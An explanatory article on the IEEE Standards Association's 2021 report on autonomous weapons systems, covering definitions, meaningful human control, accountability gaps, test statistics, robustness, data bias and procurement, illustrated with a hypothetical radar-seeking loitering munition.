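# The IEEE Standards Association's 2021 report on the challenges of autonomous weapons systems

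## Who wrote the report, and what was it for?

A group of experts published *Ethical and Technical Challenges in the Development, Use, and Governance of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (the Challenges report) in May 2021 through the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA). IEEE SA is the standards-writing arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body. The report is about the gap between the general principles on autonomous weapons that many governments had already accepted and the decisions that engineers, lawyers and commanders would have to make to follow them. It does not set a technical standard or call for a ban.

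### The weapons, the talks and the law

An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) takes this common wording from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the laws of war. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, excludes remotely piloted drones from the category and counts antimissile defences as autonomous but not lethal, because they fire at missiles. States still disagreed about the definition in September 2025, according to *Towards multilateral policy on autonomous weapon systems* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

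Governments discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons which are excessively injurious or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols each cover one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers, but there is none on AWS. The CCW's members decided in 2013 to take up the subject, held their first talks in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in December 2016, as Righetti et al. (2018) recount in an IEEE magazine. Despite its name, the GGE is a forum of state delegations. It works by consensus, so one government can hold up a text. The talks continue. The GGE adopted the report of its 2024–2026 sessions on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (Foulkes, 2026) reported that the United States, Russia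 and Israel were still resisting binding rules in November.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs these weapons. Three of its duties matter most here. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks that they should expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Attackers must also take feasible precautions. According to Brehm (2019), in *Targeting people*, this includes doing "everything feasible" to verify that the law does not protect their target, and sparing anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through capture, wounds, sickness or a clear wish to surrender.

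IHL also has rules for the weapon itself, apart from any particular attack. SIPRI (2023) distinguishes inherently indiscriminate weapons, which nobody may use anywhere, from indiscriminate use of an otherwise lawful weapon. A munition that homes in on large ships might be acceptable in open sea but unlawful beside a busy port. Lawyers therefore have to examine new weapons before armies field them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) includes the rules on legal review and legal advice among the limits existing law places on AWS.

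Autonomy changes the timing of these judgements. A soldier with a rifle can judge distinction and proportionality at the moment of firing, with the target in view. Someone who activates an AWS may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, and so has to make at least part of the judgement in advance. That judgement relies on what the designers and testers have learned about the machine, so a commander's compliance with the law depends partly on the engineers' work.

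### Eleven principles and a munition

In 2019 the CCW's members adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles on these weapons. Three of them mostly restate existing law: IHL applies fully to all weapons systems; states must ensure accountability for developing and using them, including through a responsible chain of human command; and a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

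Under one principle, humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and states should consider this across the weapon's entire life cycle. Under another, interaction between human and machine should ensure that use of the weapon complies with the law, and the quality and extent of that interaction should reflect the operational context and the capabilities of the whole system. Under two others, states should consider the risks of hacking, false data, acquisition by terrorist groups and proliferation, and should make risk assessment part of design, development, testing and deployment.

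The remaining four are about how governments should conduct the debate. Governments should consider whether the technology could help armies comply with IHL, avoid describing machines as if they were human, avoid hampering peaceful uses, and treat the CCW as an appropriate place for the work.

Suppose an army wants a munition that circles over an area for two hours, searches for the radar emissions of air-defence vehicles and dives on the first vehicle it detects. The designer knows from the principles that humans must retain responsibility, but not whether the operator needs a live radio link, how many seconds the operator should have to call off a dive, or what the munition should do if the link fails. The tester knows that testing should include risk assessment, but has no error rate to test against and no list of the terrain, weather and decoys that a fair test would include. The commander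 has to decide how large the search area can be, and how long the search can last, before launching the munition no longer counts as a real decision about an attack. Two armies could answer these questions differently, field very different weapons, and both claim in good faith to follow the eleven principles.

Some of this vagueness probably comes from the consensus rule, since a text that every delegation must accept tends to leave out whatever they dispute. The complaint was already familiar when the IEEE group met. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) had blamed the lack of a technically specific common language for proposals that failed to address one another, and had also asked how to write international rules that are "both implementable and certifiable". In June 2019, SIPRI and the ICRC held a two-day workshop in Stockholm on human control, meaning the human understanding,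 judgement and ability to intervene that a lawful and acceptable use of force is said to require. The resulting question, according to SIPRI (2020), was what type and degree of control is needed in practice. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published a month before the Challenges report, said that even the 2019 agreement that humans must retain responsibility had mainly shifted the argument to what this means in practice.

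### What IEEE had done before

IEEE's work on the subject began in April 2016, when the IEEE Standards Association launched a global initiative on ethics in the design of autonomous systems. The initiative was part of the Industry Connections programme, and its task was to identify needs and build consensus for later standards, certifications and codes of conduct. Its main product was a long discussion document, *Ethically Aligned Design*. IEEE published the first version in 2016, with a chapter of about a dozen pages titled "Reframing Autonomous Weapons Systems".

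The 2017 revision still covered the chapter's subject. By then thirteen committees were contributing, and their topics included weapons, personal data, economics and the embedding of values in machines, according to *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics*, a 2018 paper. People other than engineers also took part. Denise Garcia, a professor at Northeastern University who also sat on the International Panel for the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, belonged to the initiative's weapons group, according to HCSS, a research institute in The Hague.

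IEEE's main work on ethics then moved away from autonomous weapons systems (AWS). In 2019 it published what it called the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a general code of ethics for autonomous and intelligent systems. *Penn GRASP Lab Initiative on Social Implications of Autonomous Military Systems* (Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek, 2021) contrasts that code with the specific focus on AWS that IEEE had piloted in the 2017 version. In November 2021 the paper described that focus as "still under development". Miracchi, Horowitz and Koditschek, a philosopher, a political scientist and a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted robotics as a profession to adopt its own guidance.

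Another part of IEEE, the ethics committee for robotics and automation, had meanwhile chosen lethal autonomous weapons as the first topic in a series of opinion pieces meant to separate hype from reality. Righetti et al. wrote that piece. They described a debate in which ten non-governmental organisations, led by Human Rights Watch, had formed a campaign for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. An engineer who did not want to join the campaign, but wanted to know what responsible work on such systems would involve, had little guidance from IEEE.

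### The group of 2020

IEEE SA convened the expert group behind the Challenges report in 2020. *How Can We Make Sure Autonomous Weapons Are Used Responsibly?* (2022), an article written for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes the group's brief. The group was to examine what makes "translating AWS principles into practice" hard, ethically and technically, and how those difficulties might affect the later development and governance of such weapons. It therefore took the existence of principles as given and looked for what stood in the way of applying them, a task that people who disagree about a ban can work on together.

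The subject was also becoming less hypothetical. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya cited the use of an autonomous armed drone against retreating forces, and the Lieber Institute's *Holding Autonomy to Account* (2021) takes this as a sign that such weapons were already a reality. Miracchi and colleagues still wrote that November that there seemed to be no public reports of lethal deployments, but they relied on a study from January 2020, before the Libya finding.

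Miracchi and colleagues cite the Challenges report under "E. Bloch et al.", with IEEE SA as publisher and May 2021 as the date. This citation names only the first author, and neither the Spectrum article nor IEEE's later catalogue summary lists the group's members. Ariel Conn is the person most often named in public in connection with the report. In its biography of her, HCSS names her as the leader of IEEE SA's Research Group on Issues of Autonomy and AI for Defense Systems and lists the Challenges report among the publications "from this effort". Conn has degrees in English, physics and geophysics. She worked earlier at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, where she presented *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*, a podcast whose listeners were invited to sign a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. She has also given public statements on these weapons at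 the United Nations, according to GESDA's *Ariel Conn*. She spoke there as an outside expert, which links her to the diplomatic process but is not the same as having served in the GGE.

On the biography's account one could take the Challenges report for the Research Group's own work. IEEE draws the line differently. In October 2024 the Research Group published a white paper, the Lifecycle framework, which locates human decisions at each stage of a military system's life. The catalogue summary of IEEE Standards Association's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024) names the Challenges report as one of two foundations for the new work and attributes it to "a predecessor independent group under IEEE SA auspices". (The other foundation is *Ethically Aligned Design*. The summary dates it to 2019 but links to the 2017 version, the one that still covered weapons.)

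IEEE's attribution is the better one to follow. The publisher had reason to distinguish the two groups in its summary, whereas a short biography tends to run a person's related projects together. The two accounts are also easy to reconcile: the 2020 group wrote the Challenges report, and a successor group led by Conn continued the work and counts the earlier report as part of it.

The terms "independent" and "under IEEE SA auspices" indicate that the report has a modest formal status. IEEE SA brought the experts together and published what they wrote, and Miracchi and colleagues even say that it commissioned the document, but the findings are not an IEEE position on AWS. The report is not an IEEE standard either, which would have required the IEEE SA Standards Board to authorise a project and later approve the finished text. A company or defence ministry therefore cannot certify a weapon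 against the Challenges report, and engineers can ignore it without breaching an IEEE rule. The successor group's entry in the IEEE SA catalogue lists a published white paper, but no active standards or projects to develop one. The experts evidently did not consider the Challenges report final, since the Spectrum article invited engineers in other fields to comment on it until December 2022.

### Ten steps in order

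The report divides its subject into ten parts, which Miracchi and colleagues describe as "roughly sequential". They explain that clear technical definitions come first because nobody can state specific legal obligations without them. Those obligations then support guidelines for designing, developing, testing, operating and verifying the weapons.

For the circling munition, someone first has to decide what "selecting a target" means. On one reading, the munition selects a target when it detects a radar and begins its dive. On another, a person selected the target by loading the list of radar signatures and drawing the boundary of the search area, and the munition merely found a match. If the second reading holds, a lawyer can attach a duty to the person who loaded the list, such as establishing that no civilian radar in the area has a similar signature. The designer can turn that duty into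 a requirement, such as a minimum difference between signatures below which the munition must not attack. The tester needs that requirement to know what to measure, and the commander needs the test results to know where the munition is fit for use. If the first reading holds, the duty falls on different people and the requirements change.

The sequence cannot be strict, however. If tests show that the munition cannot tell two radars apart in heavy rain, the lawyers and designers have to return to a question they thought they had settled. And if all the later work had to wait for an agreed definition, it could not have started yet, because states remain divided. Engineers can study how a sensor fails, or how an operator responds to a warning, before diplomats agree on which weapons count as autonomous.

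The ten parts also call for different people. Miracchi and colleagues say the parts draw on varying mixtures of robotics, law and ethics, military doctrine and history, international politics, engineering education and the study of how people work with machines. A roboticist can estimate how often the munition will mistake one radar for another, but isn't qualified to say how many such mistakes the law allows. That question is for a lawyer, who first needs the estimate and some idea of how far to trust it.

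## Which problems of definition, human control and accountability does it raise?

The Challenges report sorts more than 60 difficulties into ten categories, including common language, human control and legal obligations. Ariel Conn explained the problems of language and control to roboticists in Philadelphia in May 2022, at a workshop summarised in *Report on the ICRA'22 Workshop on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Koditschek, Titus and Hamilton, 2022). Conn said that people used the same words for today's advanced drones and for general AI, despite the huge technological gap between them. Delegations in Geneva roughly agreed that human control should be "meaningful", Conn added, but it was very hard to turn that phrase into terms anyone could act on, let alone computer code.

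The legal problem depends partly on the other two. Denise Garcia, a coauthor of the Challenges report, told the same workshop that existing IHL would not be enough for these weapons, partly because they make it harder to assign responsibility. States have taken a more permissive view. SIPRI found in 2023 that they seemed to agree that IHL lets people rely on an AWS for at least part of what the law requires of them. People still hold the duties, but it is unclear which tasks they may leave to a machine. An army might let a sensor check whether a signal matches a known military radar, but still want a person to judge whether destroying that radar justifies the expected harm to civilians nearby.

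### A definition that covers old weapons

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from a US Department of Defense directive issued in November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that, under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention.

Many older weapons meet that test. A crew fires an anti-radiation missile towards an area, and the missile homes in on a radar it detects there. Sailors switch on a missile-defence system, which tracks and shoots down whatever matches its settings. A soldier lays a landmine, and a footstep sets it off weeks later. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that all three have existed for decades. Many states have banned antipersonnel mines by treaty, but radar-seeking missiles and missile defences are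 widely accepted as lawful. A ban that used the 2012 directive's wording would outlaw them, so a navy that depends on its missile defences would have a reason to oppose it, regardless of its view on autonomous weapons that target people.

Narrower definitions have the opposite fault of covering too little. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. This was an easy promise because hardly any machine could then have met that definition. The ministry has since softened its definition.

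Lundgren and Wood also criticise a definition by the philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard, under which an AWS must be able to change its own internal states and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. They argue that no army could properly test such a weapon before using it, so the definition makes every AWS unlawful from the start. Their objection works against a weapon that rewrites its own rules after testing. But Taddeo and Blanchard make that ability optional, and even a missile's computer can change its internal state by updating its estimate of where the target is.

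The GGE's own draft definition of December 2025, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The chair's team had put "identify" back into the text, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Including "identify" might exclude a pressure mine, which arguably identifies nothing, but not a radar-seeking missile. The definition the GGE agreed in 2026 also requires that the weapon can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood still find this too broad, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill people on the ground.

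The 2026 talks helped with the circling munition, where it was unclear whether the person who loads the radar signatures has already selected the target. According to a UN transcript, the chair explained that a weapon still falls within the definition if people give it a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack. On that reading, the munition falls within the definition even though a person loaded the signatures.

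People can agree on a sentence and still understand "autonomous" differently. Engineers tend to treat autonomy as a matter of degree and apply the word to particular functions. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, defines autonomy as a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals, and distinguishes it from intelligence, the ability to work out the best course of action. The munition has plenty of latitude because it has two hours to search a large area, but it needs little intelligence to match a radar signal. A program that only recommends targets to an officer may be far more intelligent but have no latitude to fire.

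An engineer who tells a delegation that a missile is "highly autonomous" may mean only that it steers itself well, but the delegation may think he means that nobody controls whom it kills. A lawyer is more likely to ask what the person who activated the weapon could foresee, and a diplomat needs a category that can define what a treaty covers.

### Assessing capabilities one at a time

Conn and colleagues argued in May 2025 that governments should stop treating autonomous weapons systems as a class of weapons. Governments usually classify weapons by munition, delivery system or purpose, and designers can add autonomy to almost any of them. A single weapon may contain many autonomous functions, from navigation to target recognition, and an error in one can spread to others. This makes it hard to say at what point the whole weapon stops being "human controlled".

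They also argue that a system's autonomy is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Few people worry about a robot that plans its own path. Antipersonnel mines cause serious ethical problems without any AI, and a system that only advises human officers could increase civilian deaths without counting as an AWS. Wood and colleagues similarly complain in *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) that most criticism of military "AI" is aimed at a term that covers many systems with different tasks and limitations.

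Conn and colleagues propose two kinds of database. A public, international one would list autonomous capabilities with their intended uses, programming techniques and known risks. The developers of each weapon would keep a longer and probably secret record, which would also cover the weapon's components, how its capabilities interact, and what people should watch for at each stage from design to deployment.

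The report's worked example is facial recognition, whose risks vary with the task. In authentication, a firing system checks whether a face belongs to one particular person. In identification, a loitering munition might search a public place for a known individual. Classification picks out everyone who shares a feature, such as wearing glasses. The developer's record would cover the capability throughout the weapon's life. Designers would consider whether the training images represent the people the weapon will encounter, and whether the army needs to target individuals at all. Buyers would watch for changes made during contract negotiations, which can introduce vulnerabilities. Testers would have to establish whether the system can recognise that someone is wounded or surrendering, and whether a disguise defeats it. In the field, a person decides to attack before the camera finds the face,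 so the decision is sound only if the situation does not change in between.

Conn and colleagues also want testers to ask what a recognition rate of 96% means. A general definition of AWS would not prompt that question. Suppose a camera scans 1,000 people, one of whom is the target, and the system recognises the target 96% of the time but also wrongly flags 4% of everyone else. It will flag about 40 bystanders, so only about one in 43 matches will be the target. If 96% is instead the share of all judgements that are correct, a system that never flagged anyone would score 99.9% despite missing the target.

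The case for a general definition starts from what these weapons have in common. ICRC (2026) argues that, after activation, the surroundings trigger the strike through a generalised target profile, and the user cannot determine the outcome in advance. This applies to weapons that look for radars, weapons that look for faces, and capabilities not yet entered in any database. The ICRC therefore wants binding rules that prohibit some AWS and restrict others. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) proposes a general legal obligation to retain meaningful human control over the use of force. Sauer concedes that this would be hard to negotiate, since it needs new diplomatic language and armies value autonomy, but considers the strategic and ethical risks of going without it greater.

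A general rule also gives some protection when capabilities that look harmless separately become dangerous together. Conn and colleagues want developers to record such interactions, but developers can record only those they notice. However, a rule that covers only AWS can miss AI systems that help officers choose targets. SIPRI notes that some participants in the debate think these systems raise similar concerns. Governments could combine a general rule with an assessment of capabilities. The rule might require users to be able to foresee and limit an attack's effects, and the assessment could then establish whether a given weapon allows this. Lundgren and Wood suggest a similar approach to the definition itself, with a broad base for fundamental norms and narrower terms that lawmakers add for particular weapons and purposes.

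### Control before the attack and during it

Human control can mean that a person approves or stops an attack as it happens. It can also mean deciding beforehand what the weapon may attack, where and for how long it may search, and how its operators train. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint SIPRI and ICRC report, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue that armies need both.

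They group the practical measures under three headings. The first is the weapon's parameters of use. For the circling munition, the army could restrict the list of radars, shrink the search area, cut the two hours to twenty minutes and make the munition disarm itself if it finds nothing. The second is the environment. The commander could use the munition only where there are no civilians, or keep them out while it flies. The third is interaction between human and machine, such as a radio link through which an operator can watch the munition and call off a dive. In their view, IHL requires that the measures together give the user "reasonable certainty" about the effects of the attack and the ability to limit them. Ethical concerns may justify stricter limits, especially on weapons that target people.

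The philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus offered the Philadelphia workshop a way to judge how much control is enough. Koditschek and colleagues call it "permissible uncertainty", meaning how much a person in a given role can be unsure of about the weapon and still act responsibly. A commander might responsibly launch the munition without knowing which of six air-defence vehicles it will hit, but not without knowing whether there is a civilian radar in the area. Setting these limits would give designers and testers a clearer idea of what they need to find out for the commander.

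Control at the last moment lets a person respond to something nobody foresaw, but that person may have very little time. Suppose a munition detects a radar from three kilometres away and dives at 150 metres per second. The operator has 20 seconds to look at the alert, compare it with other information and send a command. If five munitions find targets at once, the operator has four seconds for each, less any delay on the radio link.

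Under such pressure, people tend to show automation bias, relying on an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An operator who has seen 200 correct alerts has little reason to suspect the next one and may stop checking. Someone who has seen many false alarms may make the opposite mistake and cancel a sound attack. A poor interface makes both errors more likely. If the screen shows "air-defence radar, 97%" but not the raw signal or a map of nearby civilian sites, the operator has no basis for disagreeing with the system.

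Designers can make a weapon attack unless the operator cancels, or only if the operator approves. Requiring approval may reduce automation bias, because the attack no longer goes ahead when the operator does nothing. But it doesn't give the operator more time to decide, and an operator with four seconds may simply approve every attack.

In 2019 the engineer Mary Cummings proposed relying more on human certification. Manufacturers, and the military branches that buy from them, would have to certify that their weapons can be used safely and responsibly, and prove that they have strong safeguards against hacking. The international standards for this certification did not yet exist. Her proposal would move much of the work from an operator who has only seconds to people who can spend months examining the weapon. Ryan Gariepy, a robotics executive, gave the Philadelphia workshop a practical reason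 to favour such rules, saying it is easier to ask for proof that a machine has a standard feature than for proof that it lacks a forbidden one.

However, certification cannot replace the measures that Boulanin and colleagues describe. A certificate applies to a weapon, while IHL requires assessments specific to the context of use, as the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) stresses. A useful certificate would therefore have to state the conditions in which it holds, such as a minimum distance from civilian radars. Those conditions would be the same kind of limit on use that the SIPRI and ICRC project recommends. The commander would know how far to trust the munition within those limits, but would still have to find out whether the planned attack falls within them.

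### One unlawful strike

Suppose the munition dives through heavy rain onto a truck carrying a civilian weather radar and kills two technicians. An inquiry finds the attack unlawful because the army had the information to prevent it but failed to use that information. Who is to blame?

The commander chose the area and the time, and could have cancelled the launch. The commander also knew that rain was coming, but the manual listed the munition as tested in bad weather. To prove a war crime, a prosecutor would normally have to show intent or knowledge, and the commander had neither. "Command responsibility" does not obviously help, because in international criminal law it concerns superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, and a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. The debate about military AI often uses the term more loosely, and HCSS's *The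 International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025) warns states to examine that use critically.

The operator could have called off the dive, but had four seconds to do so, and the screen showed a match. The tester, unlike the operator, knew that the munition had confused two similar radars in the few trials held in rain, and had recorded this in an annex to the test report. But testers do not approve launches, and this one did not know where the army would use the munition.

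The buyer, an official in the defence ministry, read the annex and accepted the munition anyway, expecting the army to use it in a dry region. Buyers have a good deal of authority. During procurement, states specify how people will interact with the weapon, carry out legal reviews and seek assurance that it works, according to SIPRI (2026). This buyer could have demanded more tests or a warning in the manual, but had no say in the attack two years later. The developer had set the threshold at which a signal counts as a match, and knew that the software had few examples of civilian radars to compare it with. The developer could have raised the threshold, but the weapon would then have missed more real targets, and the contract rewarded the developer for hits.

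No one who knew about the weakness had the power to stop the attack. The state remains responsible under international law for what its forces do and may owe compensation, but that doesn't settle which person should have acted differently. Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that fully autonomous weapons would create a "gap in accountability". The GGE's draft keeps the guiding principle that rules out blaming the munition, which the campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed in its statement on *Box V* (2026). But the principle doesn't help an inquiry choose among the five people.

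Civil liability might fill some of the gap in accountability. Peter Asaro, in an article from the Future of Life Institute, contrasts weapons with self-driving cars, for which companies such as Volvo intended to accept strict liability. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for accidental harm even if nobody proves fault, so it has a reason to build safer machines. Liability for autonomous weapons is much less clear. Cummings pointed out that the United States protects weapons manufacturers from liability for accidents on the battlefield, and wanted that policy to end.

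### Assigning decisions to stages

The successor group addresses this kind of case in its Lifecycle framework, IEEE's *A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), which maps the human decisions at each stage of a military system's life. The framework offers a detailed way to identify the technical considerations behind legal requirements and to determine human responsibility throughout. Conn and colleagues combine it with a "chain of responsibility", a model in which everyone who interacts with a system has a duty to take reasonable care that their own part is safe. After an accident, investigators go back through the system's whole life to find where someone breached that duty. Conn and colleagues compare this to aviation, where a decision made long before the flight may cause a collision.

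The approach would help in some ways with the weather radar example. The tester's finding would go into a record that the buyer, the trainers and the commander all use, instead of an annex that only the buyer reads. The buyer would have to name the conditions in which the army may use the munition, and the trainers would have to teach operators about rain. If the commander launched anyway, the record would prove that the commander knew. If the warning got lost, investigators could see who had failed to pass it on.

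Better records alone would not close the gap. The tester would still need the authority to block use in rain, or at least a rule that nobody may launch without resolving the warning. A white paper cannot grant that authority, and only national law or military regulations can make a breach of duty punishable. Conn and colleagues also expect each weapon's record to remain largely secret, so the technicians' families could not use it unless a court or an independent investigator had the power to open it.

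All five people may also have taken reasonable care. The tester may have run every trial the budget allowed, the buyer may have had good reason to expect dry weather, and the commander may have followed the manual. The strike would then be unlawful even though no individual had breached a duty. A state could decide in advance to make a particular office answerable for such cases, or to pay compensation without proof of fault. Otherwise, the framework can help explain the strike and prevent another, but there may still be nobody answerable to the families.

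## Which technical and practical problems does it raise?

The other seven categories in the Challenges report are robustness, testing and evaluation, risk, operational constraints, data, procurement and non-military use. Conn wrote in IEEE Spectrum in 2022 that many of the challenges resemble those in other fields developing autonomous systems. Engineers who build driverless cars, for instance, also have to prepare them for unfamiliar roads. An army, however, has to expect its enemy to interfere with its weapons, while few people try to make a car crash.

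A robust system keeps working acceptably when conditions differ from those its designers expected. According to *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard*, a paper on IEEE's project for a standard on fail-safe design, autonomous systems can fail when their surroundings put stress on them, their models of those surroundings are inadequate, or their parts wear out. All three could affect the circling munition. Heavy rain could weaken a radar's signal, the designers may have left civilian weather radars out of their model, and the receiver may have degraded after five years in a depot.

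### Three thousand flights

Suppose an army will buy the munition only if it dives on the wrong object in fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.001, that probability first drops below 5% at 2,995 flights, and it is lower still for any higher p. If the munition completes about 3,000 test flights without a failure, the testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

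Even a good weapon can easily fail this test. A munition that goes wrong on average once in 3,000 flights, a third of the rate the army allows, still has about a 63% chance of at least one failure during the test. A test that allows one failure takes about 4,700 flights.

The calculation assumes that the flights are independent, that they represent the conditions of use, and that the munition does not change. If the testers replay 30 recorded battlefields 100 times each with small variations, they may have little more evidence than from 30 flights, which would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 10.

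Suppose all 3,000 test flights took place in dry weather, but the army will fly in rain 10% of the time, and the munition fails on 1 in 50 rainy flights. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 500, twice the limit, even though it never failed in testing. If the testers had made 300 of the flights in rain, they would almost certainly have seen a failure. But even 300 flights in rain without a failure would show only that the failure rate in rain is below about 1 in 100. Five kinds of terrain, four of weather and three levels of jamming make 60 combinations, and testing each to the original standard would take about 180,000 flights.

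How much of this testing the munition needs depends on how it recognises a radar. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, cite the Harpy, an Israeli radar-seeking munition from the late 1980s, as predictable because its tracking functions are simple. Engineers who understand such a mechanism can often predict how it will behave in untested conditions.

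Verification is much harder with machine learning, in which software learns from examples. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, explain that engineers struggle to apply formal verification methods to such systems, so they rely mainly on simulations and operational tests. These give only a partial picture. Engineers may also be unable to explain how a system got from a signal to a decision, which makes it hard to know what to fix after a failure. Simulation can make 180,000 flights affordable, but engineers still need enough real flights to check that simulated rain affects the munition as real rain does.

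### Updates and opponents

Suppose the army installs new software that recognises two more kinds of radar. The 3,000 flights tested the old version, so unless engineers can show that the change leaves the earlier behaviour intact, the testers have to start again. With an update every three months, they would need about 12,000 flights a year. If the munition keeps learning in the field, there is no fixed version to test.

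An update to one part can also cause errors in another. Say one company makes the munition's receiver and another makes its recognition software, and both pass their own tests. The first company then makes the receiver more sensitive. The software now gets faint signals of a kind that was not in its training data, and misidentifies some of them. Both parts still meet their specifications, so the army would find the fault only by testing the whole munition again.

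Enemies are a harder problem because they will look for the cases in which the munition fails and try to recreate them, whereas random trials measure how often it fails in ordinary use. If the munition mistakes a certain pattern of signals for an air-defence radar, the enemy can broadcast that pattern from cheap decoys every day, even if it is so rare that it never comes up in 3,000 flights. Goussac and Boulanin draw a related lesson from Ukraine, where an advantage from AI can disappear within months as the other side develops countermeasures. Armies therefore want frequent updates, which leave less time to test each one.

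Testing after updates has become somewhat easier since 2021. In November 2025 the UK's Defence AI Centre launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena, which Goussac and Boulanin describe as a standard platform for comparing models with the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Testers could use it to run the same checks on each new version, but they would still need to test the complete weapon against people trying to defeat it. People have been slower to agree on what to measure. *A Shared Vocabulary for Military AI* (Richard, 2026), a summary of a UN webinar held that May, includes accuracy and predictability among the terms whose practical meaning people still dispute.

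### Data from the wrong places

Simmons-Edler and colleagues use "brittleness" to mean the often rapid decline in an AI system's performance when conditions differ from those in its training data, even in ways a person would think irrelevant. Their example is a targeting model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

If developers keep adjusting a system after repeated trials in temperate Europe, they may fit it too closely to that setting, and it will then do worse in the tropics even if its training data included tropical scenes. The trials also lose value as evidence, since the developers have tuned the system to pass them.

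Good military data is hard to get. An army can record its own radars for thousands of hours, but may be unable to record an enemy's newest model until war starts. Data about people also raises the problem of bias, which a single accuracy figure can hide. Suppose a system correctly classifies 99% of people from one ethnic group and 80% from another. If the first group supplies 95% of the test images, the overall accuracy is still 98%. Goussac and Boulanin found that nearly every policy framework they examined calls for reducing bias, but that the frameworks do not specify which kinds.

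Enemies may also corrupt data, for example by getting into a supplier's network and relabelling military radars as civilian. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, lists data management, cyber security and testing as the technical challenges the British government faces in developing automated military systems.

### Jamming and capture

The designer has to decide what the munition will do when it loses its radio link. If it aborts the attack, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it carries on, jamming stops the operator from calling off a dive. A compromise would be to let it continue only against a radar the operator has already approved, and only for a minute or two.

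Goussac and Boulanin report that Russian jamming can disrupt the links that remotely controlled drones depend on, so Ukraine has turned to AI-enabled drones that can conduct part of an attack by themselves. Jamming is therefore less likely to stop an attack, but people have less chance to intervene, and more depends on earlier testing.

Armies are also buying more drones that are cheap enough to lose. If one lands without exploding, the enemy may recover its receiver, software and list of radar signatures. Enemy engineers could then test decoys against the real software as often as they like, perhaps more often than the army's own testers did. Designers can make the drone erase its memory when it crashes, but investigators would then lose the record they need after an unlawful strike, unless the drone had already transmitted it.

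### Limits and risks

Some of these problems matter less if the army restricts how it uses the weapon. ICRC's *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* distinguishes between knowing how a system works and knowing what the outcome will be. The limits on use that Boulanin and colleagues recommend can make the outcome more predictable even when it remains unclear how the system works.

Suppose mobile civilian radars enter the munition's search area at random, on average once every 20 hours. The chance that one will arrive after the commander has checked the area is about 10% in a two-hour flight and less than 2% in a twenty-minute flight. But the shorter flight will miss some air-defence vehicles, so the commander has to weigh that loss against the risk to civilians.

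In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (2021), Stumborg, Roh and Rosen of CNA, an American research organisation, drew up 565 questions to help with such judgements. They collected the questions from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. One group of questions covers whether a mission's length and area invalidate the risk assessment made before it, and another covers whether autonomy brings enough military advantage to justify the added risk. Commanders could use the questions as a checklist, and buyers could turn them into requirements that testers can measure. "Can the munition tell that it has left its search area?" might become "The munition shall detect within one second that it has left its search area." A checklist cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, so somebody still has to choose figures such as the 1 in 1,000 or the one second.

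### What the contract allows

Goussac and Boulanin point out that a purchasing contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for certain risks and failures. If a ministry buys the munition as a sealed product, its testers can count hits and misses, but they cannot check whether the training data included civilian radars, see how narrowly the software rejected a wrong match, or run the software on new recordings. If the ministry asks for access later, the supplier can refuse, citing commercial secrecy, or charge a high price.

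Goussac and Boulanin want states to settle such matters before they invite bids. They recommend that governments publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and testing protocols. Governments would also need their own experts, or outside evaluators they trust, to check what suppliers claim.

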